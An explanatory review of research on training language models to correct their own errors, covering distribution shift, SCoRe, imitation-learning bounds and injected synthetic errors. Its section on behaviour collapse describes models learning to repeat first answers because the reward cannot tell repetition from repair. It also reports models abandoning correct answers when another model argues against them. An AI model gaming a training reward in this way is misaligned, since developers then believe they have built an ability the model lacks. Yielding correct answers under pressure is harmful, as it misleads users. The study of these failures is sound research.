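# Why self-correction learned by language models fails on unfamiliar errors

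## What self-correction is and how it is trained

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake affects whatever follows. In self-correction, the model replaces its own wrong answer or step with a right one. Developers want models to do this reliably because in most uses nobody checks the output line by line, and a model working through a long problem will probably make a mistake somewhere.

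*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model calculates 1234 × 5678 by adding partial products. The text gives the sum of 9872 and 86380 as 106252 instead of 96252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the same addition with the correct result and the rest of the calculation. A training text that contains an error followed by its correction is called a correction trace. Saying that a model "recognises" an error means only that its output contains such a remark or an equivalent one.

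Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one at first. One explanation is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number takes a long time, but multiplying the factors to check them takes a moment. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest another explanation, that models often have the knowledge a problem needs but fail to use it on the first try. For example, a strong model can often fill in part of a proof when given the rest, yet fail to write the whole proof from scratch. Both explanations are true of some tasks and false of others, and much of the disagreement over self-correction arises because people tested different tasks.

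### Where the correction happens

In the simplest setting, the model finishes an answer and then gets an instruction to check it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of finding the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. In its first attempt, the model reaches 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. The model is then told that there might be an error, and its second attempt correctly gives 3. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was wrong, so the model has to decide whether to change anything.

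A model can also correct itself within a single chain of reasoning without being told to, as in the multiplication above. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "post-hoc" correction of a finished response from "generation-time" correction of its intermediate steps.

In the remaining setting, the model also receives outside feedback, such as a failed software test, a search result or a person's comment. Huang and colleagues reserve the word "intrinsic" for correction without such feedback. The distinction matters because fixing a program after a failed test shows that a model can use an error message, but not that it can find the error unaided.

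Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the information it has. Otherwise, correction may seem useful only because it makes up for a bad prompt. Huang and colleagues found an example in a constrained writing task. With the original prompts, correction had raised the score from 44 to 67. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and correction lowered the score to 75.1.

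### Two ways of training it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts by making each token more probable given the tokens before it. For self-correction, the examples are correction traces, which can come from people, a stronger model, a program that plants errors, or the model's own recorded output.

Done naively, this has an awkward side effect, since the example contains an error and the model learns to produce that too. The usual remedy is to mask the loss on the erroneous part. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the training objective as

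L = − Σₜ mₜ · log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens of the wrong answer and 1 elsewhere. A token with mₜ = 0 adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the model towards writing it. It does remain in the context on which the later tokens depend. In the multiplication example, the model learns what to write after 106252 without learning to write 106252.

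*Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) gives two reasons for masking errors: training on false statements could make a model produce more of them, and a model should not make mistakes just to correct them. Masking also works for agents, which act through tools over many steps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches recordings of software repair for terminal error messages and masks the actions that caused them, which improved performance by over 2 points.

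Even with masking, a model can learn to produce text that looks like a correction without getting better at correcting errors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied errors caused by steering, an intervention on the model's internal activations that pushes its text off topic. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on masked traces made it start again more often as the proportion of traces in the data rose from 10% to 90%, but its attempts at correction succeeded no more often than before. The steering stayed on throughout, which may have limited how good any new attempt could be, and the experiment tested only one recipe on one small model. Even so, the result is a reason not to count an apology as a successful correction.

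In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the checker usually compares the final answer with the known one. SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, uses RL to train the model over two attempts at each problem and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

SFT and RL differ in where the mistakes come from, which matters for unfamiliar errors. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text written so far as the state in which the model chooses its next token. SFT on supplied traces trains the model in states that somebody else's text led to. In use, the model continues from its own text, so SFT may never cover errors that arise only there. RL trains on the model's own states, but it can only reward a repair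 that the model at least occasionally produces, whereas a supplied trace can show it one it would hardly ever have found.

### How use departs from training

Whichever method developers choose, the model learns to correct from a particular mix of problems, errors and repairs, called its correction distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the cases the model encounters in use. Self-correction is subject to at least five kinds of shift.

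| What differs | For example, in training | For example, in use | Section that takes it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A program, another model, or an earlier version of this one | The trained model itself | "Training on recorded mistakes and meeting the model's own"; "Training on artificial errors" |
| Type of error | A dropped carry | A misread question | "Transfer to new error types, subjects and languages" |
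| Subject | School arithmetic | Program code, or a problem in another language | "Transfer to new error types, subjects and languages" |
| Whose turn it stands in | The model's own answer | A message from the user | "Errors in the model's own text and errors shown by someone else" |
| How far back it lies | The step just before | An action twenty steps ago, with consequences since | "Recovery from errors by agents that act over many steps" |

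In practice these shifts tend to occur together, and separating them takes care. Wu and colleagues isolated the shift in the first row by keeping the task fixed and inserting errors that closely resembled the model's own, and recognition still fell steeply in most of their tests. Under any of these shifts, the model may miss the error, or it may flag the error but fail to repair it. The section "Recognising an error and repairing it" covers these two kinds of failure, and "Training and testing self-correction for unfamiliar errors" covers what developers can do about the shifts.

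### Measuring it

For the two-attempt setting, Kumar and colleagues use five measures: accuracy at the first attempt, accuracy at the second, the difference between them, the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. The difference is the figure that most papers lead with, and it is the easiest to misread. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems twice, before and after some training (the numbers are invented):

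| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong turned right | 5 | 5 |
| Right turned wrong | 15 | 1 |
| Right at second attempt | 50 | 64 |
| Difference | −10 | +4 |

The difference has risen by 14 points, but the model repairs exactly as many mistakes as it did before. It has only learned to leave right answers alone, which is useful but doesn't make it better at correcting wrong ones.

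Training can improve the net effect of revision on accuracy even as the model corrects fewer wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own successful revisions of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, together with examples in which a right answer stayed right. The change in accuracy from first answer to revision went from −11.2 points to +0.4. The share of problems turned from wrong to right fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, so the whole improvement came from the share turned from right to wrong, which dropped from 15.8% to 2.2%. In the extreme case, which they call behaviour collapse, the trained model gives its best answer first and then hardly revises it.

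It helps to have the two kinds of change as rates as well. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, divides the repairs by the number of initially wrong answers (the recovery rate) and the spoiled answers by the number of initially right ones (the harm rate). Then

difference = (1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach an equivalent formula using the rate at which a model keeps its right answers. Self-correction can easily make a good model worse, because the model has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. A model that starts with 95 right out of 100, repairs two of its five errors and spoils three right answers ends with 94. At the same two rates, a model that starts with 50 right would end with about 68.

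A single chain of reasoning contains no second attempt to grade, so Wu and colleagues cut a text off just after its first error, let the model continue, and examine the next two steps. The recognition rate is the share of errors that the model flags as errors, and the correction rate is the share that it replaces with a correct step.

### What prompting achieves without training

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell when they were asked to review their answers and try again. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, probably because the wrong options look plausible enough that a model asked to reconsider tends to switch to one of them. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the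 known answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K. Stopping at a right answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one, so the gain mainly shows how much of the difficulty is in judging whether an answer is right.

A year later, Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature and reached much the same conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone works on general tasks, though it worked on a few unusually suitable ones, such as those whose answers break into parts that a model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

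Rewording the instruction mostly makes a model better at either keeping its right answers or correcting its wrong ones, and worse at the other. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaging over three benchmarks. When the question was simply repeated, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. It kept 96.2% and corrected 14.6% when the instruction encouraged confidence, and kept 67.8% and corrected 48.7% when the instruction encouraged criticism. Fine-tuning on questions paired with right and wrong first answers improved both abilities, which rewording the prompt had rarely done.

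Studies from 2025 and 2026 give a more mixed picture, with results that depend heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on problems chosen partly for how easily a model can check an answer. The extreme case is SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but trivial to check. On SAT, self-correction raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. That share reached 13.25% on harder problems in general reasoning and expert knowledge. Across the sub-tasks of one reasoning benchmark, the average gain tended to be larger where two other models judged answers easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). This fits the idea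 that correction works where checking is easier than solving, although language models' judgements are only a rough measure of how easy an answer is to check.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared eleven correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Several prompting methods helped, most of all on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where one raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. Some of that gain may be recovery from a poor first prompt, because 18.6% is below the roughly 25% that guessing would have scored if the models saw each question's four options. Another method, run without the outside tools it was designed to use, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points.

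In the broadest and least encouraging of these tests, Zhang had 29 open-weight models, of up to 123 billion parameters, make a second pass over their answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Tie and colleagues recorded a first-attempt score of 81.6% for the same model on their sample of GSM8K, so here too the second pass was probably making up for a weak first one. Zhang could check the underlying records for only two of the model-and-task pairs, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

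None of this shows whether having a model revise its answer is the best use of the extra computation. In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% on GSM8K when it answered each question nine times and the most common answer was used, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model debated using the same number of responses. Stav and colleagues left comparisons of this kind to future work.

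A further prompt brings only small gains in models that already reason at length before answering. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning problems. Both groups suggest that such models do much of their correcting before they give a first answer. If so, the errors left for a second attempt are mostly ones the model has already had a chance to catch but missed.

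## Training on recorded mistakes and meeting the model's own

A model fine-tuned on correction traces later has to correct its own mistakes, which can differ from the mistakes in the traces even when those came from an earlier version of the same model. Robotics researchers ran into a similar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert.

### How errors grow when a learner only copies

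Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used recordings of a human player to train a program to steer a kart in a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Adding more recordings didn't reduce the falls, because most of the human's laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do there.

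In both games the learner's own actions took it into states that the expert had hardly ever visited. To see how much this can cost, let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. If J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

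At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of roughly ε of making its first error. After that, it may be in a situation unlike any in the recordings, where ε no longer describes its behaviour, and it could go wrong at every remaining step, up to T of them. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a version that is easy to calculate. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never recovers then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The third column below shows the expected number of steps lost, summed over all t, for such a learner with ε = 0.01. The second column shows the number lost if the learner recovers after losing three steps to each error.

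| Steps (T) | Each error costs three steps (3Tε) | Learner never recovers | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Increasing a task's length from 10 steps to 20 doubles the number of steps lost by a learner that recovers from its mistakes and nearly quadruples the number lost by one that doesn't. The growth slows on long tasks only because a learner can't lose more steps than the task has.

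The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect training data in the states the learner itself reaches. In their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a first version of the learner trains on the expert's recordings. That version then plays the game, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner got into. The next version trains on all the data gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. If ε now stands for the error rate in the learner's own states, the bound becomes

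J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight after it. When the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to T. When a single error ruins everything that follows, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

In the kart game, 15 rounds of training with DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. The benefit was smaller on a task closer to writing text. The program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess at each letter to help with the next. Its accuracy was 83.6% when it had trained with the previous letter always correct and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess does limited harm in this task because the program still sees the image of the next letter.

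It is less clear how far the quadratic bound applies to language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that copying from recordings alone can achieve linear growth. The proof requires the learner to use the logarithmic loss (as SFT does), apply the same parameters at every step, and be capable in principle of representing the expert. The expert must also always act the same way in the same state. Human and model-written text doesn't meet this last condition. For experts that vary their actions, they show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to a small u makes it linear again. Their result is compatible with the earlier bound because that bound takes the error rate per step as given, while theirs concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. They also prove that, without further assumptions, querying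 the expert during training can't improve on copying with this loss. They still expect querying to help often in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

### What carries over to self-correction

In self-correction, the state is the problem together with the attempt that the model has to correct. Each correction trace shows an error and a recovery from it, which the kart recordings mostly lacked. But the traces only show recoveries from errors that the recorded model happened to make. The same parameters produce the first attempt and the correction, so training on these traces can also change the model's first attempts, and therefore the states from which it later has to recover.

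Errors can't compound much over two attempts, so the growth with T² explains little about the two-attempt experiments. Compounding matters more in a long chain of reasoning, or for an agent that takes many actions. But even with two attempts, a low error rate on recorded attempts doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the model's own attempts.

DAgger also differs in needing an expert who can supply the right action in any state. Developers of self-correction often have only an answer checker, which can grade a repair but can't write one. RL is a natural substitute because it needs only the grades.

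### Recorded attempts against the model's own

Kumar and colleagues argued that distribution shift is a main reason SFT fails to teach self-correction. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at problems from MATH and built training sets from the output in two ways. STaR, a method by Zelikman and colleagues, keeps the cases where the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT, which Kumar and colleagues adapted from work by Welleck and colleagues, pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, whether or not the model itself made that correction. They ran three rounds of STaR and one of Pair-SFT, each with and without extra examples in which both answers were right.

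The table gives the results on 500 test problems, in percent of all problems, with SCoRe in the last row.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
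| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

None of the four SFT models corrected many more answers than the untrained model. The best of them turned 5.4% of problems from wrong to right, compared with 4.6% before training, a difference of four problems out of 500. The models varied in how many answers they changed from right to wrong. STaR on its own did this more often than the untrained model. Every trace it trained on changed the answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because every pair in Pair-SFT also changed the answer, and there the share of answers changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%.

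Kumar and colleagues tested for distribution shift directly by measuring how often the Pair-SFT model, as it trained, corrected two sets of first attempts. The "fixed" set came from the model before training, as did the errors in the training data. The "self-generated" set came from the model at its current stage of training. The correction rate on the fixed attempts rose throughout training, strongly on training problems and slightly on new ones, but the rate on self-generated attempts fell substantially.

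On new problems, the model improved slightly when the first attempt contained old errors and got worse when the errors were its own. If it had only memorised the answers to its training problems, it should have failed in both cases. First-attempt accuracy was practically unchanged after Pair-SFT (52.4%, from 52.6%), so there can't have been many fewer errors overall, as there would have been if training had removed the easy ones and left only the hard ones.

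The fall during training is harder to reconcile with the table, where the Pair-SFT model repaired slightly more of its own errors than the untrained model did. The safer conclusion is that training on recorded errors taught the model more about those errors than about its own, not that it made the model worse at correction. A gap opened even though the recorded errors came from the same model one round of fine-tuning earlier. The program-generated errors that Wu and colleagues used differ more from the model's own errors from the start.

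The same pattern appeared in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, then tested it on MBPP-R and HumanEval. On MBPP-R, the model repairs faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, it writes a program and then revises it.

| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs (MBPP-R) | First attempt (HumanEval) | Second attempt | Difference | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
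|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 | −1.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs nearly as well as one trained with SCoRe, but on average it made its own programs worse when it revised them. The two methods would have seemed about equally good if they had been tested only on MBPP-R, which uses another model's programs.

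The two benchmarks differ in more than who made the errors, though. MBPP-R, unlike HumanEval, draws on the same collection of exercises as the training data. Every program in MBPP-R is faulty, so the model never has to decide whether to leave one alone. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so Pair-SFT's −1.8 points are a net loss of three programs. SCoRe's +12.2 points are a net gain of twenty, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

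### Behaviour collapse

After right-to-right examples were added to its training data, the Pair-SFT model's second attempts at 500 problems never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Distribution shift doesn't explain this row of zeros in the MATH results. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text each model changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the STaR and Pair-SFT models often changed nothing. This is behaviour collapse, and it can happen even when the training errors match the model's own.

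The cause is what the training rewards. Suppose that early in training, the model gets a problem wrong on both attempts, and that only the second attempt earns a reward, of 1 if it is right. Training can raise this reward by teaching the model either to repair its wrong answer or to get the problem right the first time and repeat that answer. Both strategies earn 1. If a right first attempt also earns 1, repeating a right answer earns 2 in total, while repairing a wrong one still earns only 1.

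On new problems, a model that has learned to repair its answers may still recover from a bad first attempt, whereas one that has learned to repeat them will repeat the error. The training reward doesn't distinguish between the two strategies, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a large model may easily learn the direct strategy. They compare this to a known problem in meta-learning (training a model to learn new tasks from a few examples), where the model can memorise the training tasks and ignore the examples.

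RL on the model's own attempts removes the distribution shift but leaves the two strategies tied. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary RL over two attempts, rewarding only the second, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon rarely changed its answer on the second attempt. The problem gets worse as training continues, because a model that repeats its answer gives RL few revisions to reinforce.

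### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe tries to make repetition less attractive than repair. Stage I trains only the second attempt and holds the first one in place, by maximising the average of

r(y₂, y*) − β₂ · D(πθ(·|x₁) ‖ πref(·|x₁)).

Here y₂ is the second attempt, y* is the known answer, and r is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its first attempt at x₁ have moved from those of the original model, πref. A large β₂ heavily penalizes changes to the first attempt, so the model can no longer raise its reward by getting more problems right on the first attempt and has to make the second attempt better than the first. In mathematics, this penalty was ten times as strong as the ordinary KL penalty on both attempts (0.1 against 0.01), and in programming it was 25 times as strong.

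Stage II starts from the resulting model and trains both attempts, maximising the average of

r(y₁, y*) + r(y₂, y*) − β₁ · (KL penalty on both attempts).

Since this objective could bring the collapse back, the second attempt also receives a progress bonus,

b = α · (r(y₂, y*) − r(y₁, y*)),

with α = 10. Leaving out the KL penalty, the reward for the second attempt works out as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
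|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

Correcting a wrong answer now brings far more reward than repeating an answer, and the penalty for spoiling a right answer is nearly as large as the reward for a correction. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, point out that a model trained only to increase the difference between attempts can do so by making the first one worse. SCoRe limits this risk by applying the bonus only to the second attempt, so the first attempt is rewarded only for being right. When Kumar and colleagues also let reward from the second attempt count towards the first, with a smaller bonus (α = 1), the model collapsed again.

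In some experiments, the training data included stored first attempts from the original model as well as those the model wrote during training. This helped most when data were limited. The stored attempts widen the range of errors the model practises correcting, much as DAgger does by keeping data from earlier rounds.

To find out which parts of SCoRe matter, they removed them one at a time and repeated the MATH experiment.

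| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| RL on a single attempt only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No first attempts generated during training | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

The last row is probably the best evidence for the distribution-shift diagnosis. First attempts were as accurate as in full SCoRe, but without training on errors the model had freshly produced, second attempts solved a net of one more problem out of 500. Both runs use RL, whereas the comparison between SCoRe and Pair-SFT also switches from RL to SFT.

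Removing either Stage I or the bonus roughly halved the difference, so both seem to help, and neither seems essential when the other is present. Each drop amounts to only about ten problems, so I would be wary of using them to rank the two parts.

### Where the gain came from

SCoRe's main result on MATH is that the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. The published figures let us split this gain into two parts. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 points. The share that went from wrong to right rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which accounts for the other 1.2. So more than nine-tenths of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

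On HumanEval the proportions are reversed. The difference rose by 9.2 points, with 7.3 from additional repairs and 1.9 from fewer spoiled programs. The untrained model repaired 13 programs, and the trained one repaired 25.

These sums don't account for the change in first attempts. On MATH, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so the trained model had fewer errors left to repair. The share of initially wrong answers it repaired rose from just under 10% to 14.5%, a bigger improvement than the 1.2-point figure. But the share of right answers it spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%, which still accounts for most of the gain. On HumanEval, where first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, the share of faulty programs it repaired rose from about 17% to 32%.

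The split between more repairs and fewer spoiled answers also depends on the baseline. The untrained model did so badly on MATH partly because its instruction suggested that there might be an error. With Self-Refine, a prompting method by Madaan and colleagues, the same model lost only 1.0 point between attempts. Compared with that result, SCoRe's gain is 5.4 points, with 2.6 from more repairs and 2.8 from fewer spoiled answers.

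For a user who sees only the final answer, the more relevant comparison is between SCoRe's second attempt and RL on a single attempt. Single-attempt RL reached 61.8% on MATH and SCoRe reached 64.4%, so the two-stage procedure added 2.6 points but required writing every answer twice. Kumar and colleagues also found that combining correction with a majority vote worked better than using the same number of answers for voting alone. With 32 answers per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

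When Kumar and colleagues asked the MATH model for ten attempts in a row, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They think distribution shift is again the likely reason, because training had covered only the step from a first attempt to a second, and a third attempt starts from an answer the model has already revised.

### SCoRe on other models

The main experiments used two of Google's own models, which outsiders can't retrain in the same way. Kumar and colleagues also tried SCoRe on an open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and extended it to three attempts. They split Stage I into two parts, one to train the second attempt and one to train the third, each time holding the earlier attempts in place. After Stage I, accuracy on MATH rose from 16.6% at the first attempt to 23.2% at the third. After Stage II, it rose only from 23.0% to 24.0% between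 those attempts. Most of what the model had gained through correction now showed up in its first answer, which is good for accuracy but leaves little self-correction to observe. On two other sets of mathematics problems, the final model still improved by 2.2 and 1.8 points between its first and third attempts, while the untrained model got slightly worse between attempts.

Cho and colleagues had less success with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, on programming problems. During Stage I the KL penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They think this happened because the model hardly ever revised anything to begin with. When its second attempt was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two attempts are nearly the same text, a penalty for changing the first also limits changes to the second. To check this, they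 fine-tuned the model to write second attempts that differed from its first ones, and the same penalty then caused no collapse. So Stage I can strengthen a model's tendency to revise, but the model seems to need some of that tendency already.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It applied ordinary RL to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them 100 wrong solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH. The training had not taught the models to correct themselves in Korean, and it had not improved their Korean reasoning much.

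Some evidence also suggests that the restraint SCoRe teaches is specific to the situation it trains on. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reimplemented SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then showed each model a different answer from another model, along with the reasoning behind it. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned between 17% and 61% of its correct answers, depending on the challenger, and Gemma-2 9B abandoned between 25% and 83%. After SCoRe, both models answered more questions correctly on their own but abandoned correct answers at close to the old rates. Abbasloo and Cheng were proposing a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful. If the result holds up, a model can learn to keep a right answer when a standard instruction asks it to check its work, and still abandon that answer when shown an argument against it.

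## Training on artificial errors

Collecting a model's own mistakes is slow, because someone has to run the model, grade its output, and repeat this once training has changed the model. Using a program to inject errors into correct solutions takes much less work. The program records where it put each error and what the correct step was, so it can produce any number of correction traces without a separate checker.

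The same idea has worked for self-driving cars. Wu and colleagues describe a driving system that Goff and colleagues trained only on recordings of good driving. On a real car, it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Goff and colleagues then shifted the camera's position at random during training and taught the system to steer back to the middle of the lane. Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent with language models, but it largely failed.

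### Injecting errors into correct solutions

The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, gemma-3-1B-it and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and two tasks, multiplying random four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Each model had two trained versions per task. The clean version was trained only on correct worked solutions. The error-trained version was trained on a mixture of 80% correct solutions and 20% solutions with one to four errors injected at random steps.

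To inject an error, the program inserts a wrong version of a step, followed by the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake", before the correct step. Wu and colleagues masked the loss on the wrong step but left the step visible so that the model could learn what errors look like.

They also tried to make the errors realistic. They trained Qwen2.5 and gemma-2-2b-it on clean multiplication data, read through the models' mistakes, and wrote a program that imitates them. The table shows how often the program injects each kind of error.

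| Injected error | Addition steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| A carry wrongly added or left out | 50% | – |
| Two neighbouring digits replaced at random | 20% | 40% |
| One digit replaced at random | 12.5% | 25% |
| One digit replaced by another within 2 of it | 12.5% | 25% |
| A random number from −10 to 10 added | 2.5% | 5% |
| A random number from −100 to 100 added | 2.5% | 5% |

They chose these frequencies by adjusting them until the final accuracy of the separate gemma-2 model stopped improving.

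For Sudoku, they used only puzzles that can be solved by filling in "naked singles", which are cells where only one number is still possible. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row, and the other half filled a cell that was not a naked single. When they injected only invalid moves, the models didn't learn to correct errors at all.

### Injected errors compared with natural ones

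Wu and colleagues tested the error-trained version by cutting solutions off just after the first wrong step and checking whether, in its next two steps, the model recognized the error and whether it corrected it. They used 1,000 problems per task and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

They ran this test on errors from two sources. Some came from the same program that had made the training data. The rest were natural errors, which the clean version of the same model had made while solving problems. These are the recognition rates that they single out:

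| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognition held up best for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where the model recognized 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones. Its correction rate still fell from 99% to 40%. The models never corrected an error without first writing that they had made one, so dividing the correction rate by the recognition rate gives the share of recognized errors that the model corrected. This share was 99% for injected errors and 51% for natural ones.

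Qwen2.5 often repeated the same wrong step, but it isn't clear how often. Wu and colleagues state that it repeated the original error in 25% of the cases it failed to correct. They also write that when a model recognises an error without correcting it, it almost always repeats the wrong step. These statements are hard to reconcile for Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Out of 100 natural errors, it left 60 uncorrected, and it had recognised 38 of those. A 25% rate would mean 15 repeated errors, well short of almost all of the 38.

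The training improved no model's accuracy on multiplication by as much as 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama gained roughly 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing. The clean version of Qwen2.5 already solved 92% of the multiplication problems, which left little room for improvement. The clean version of Llama solved only 2.0% of them, but 52.2% of the Sudoku puzzles.

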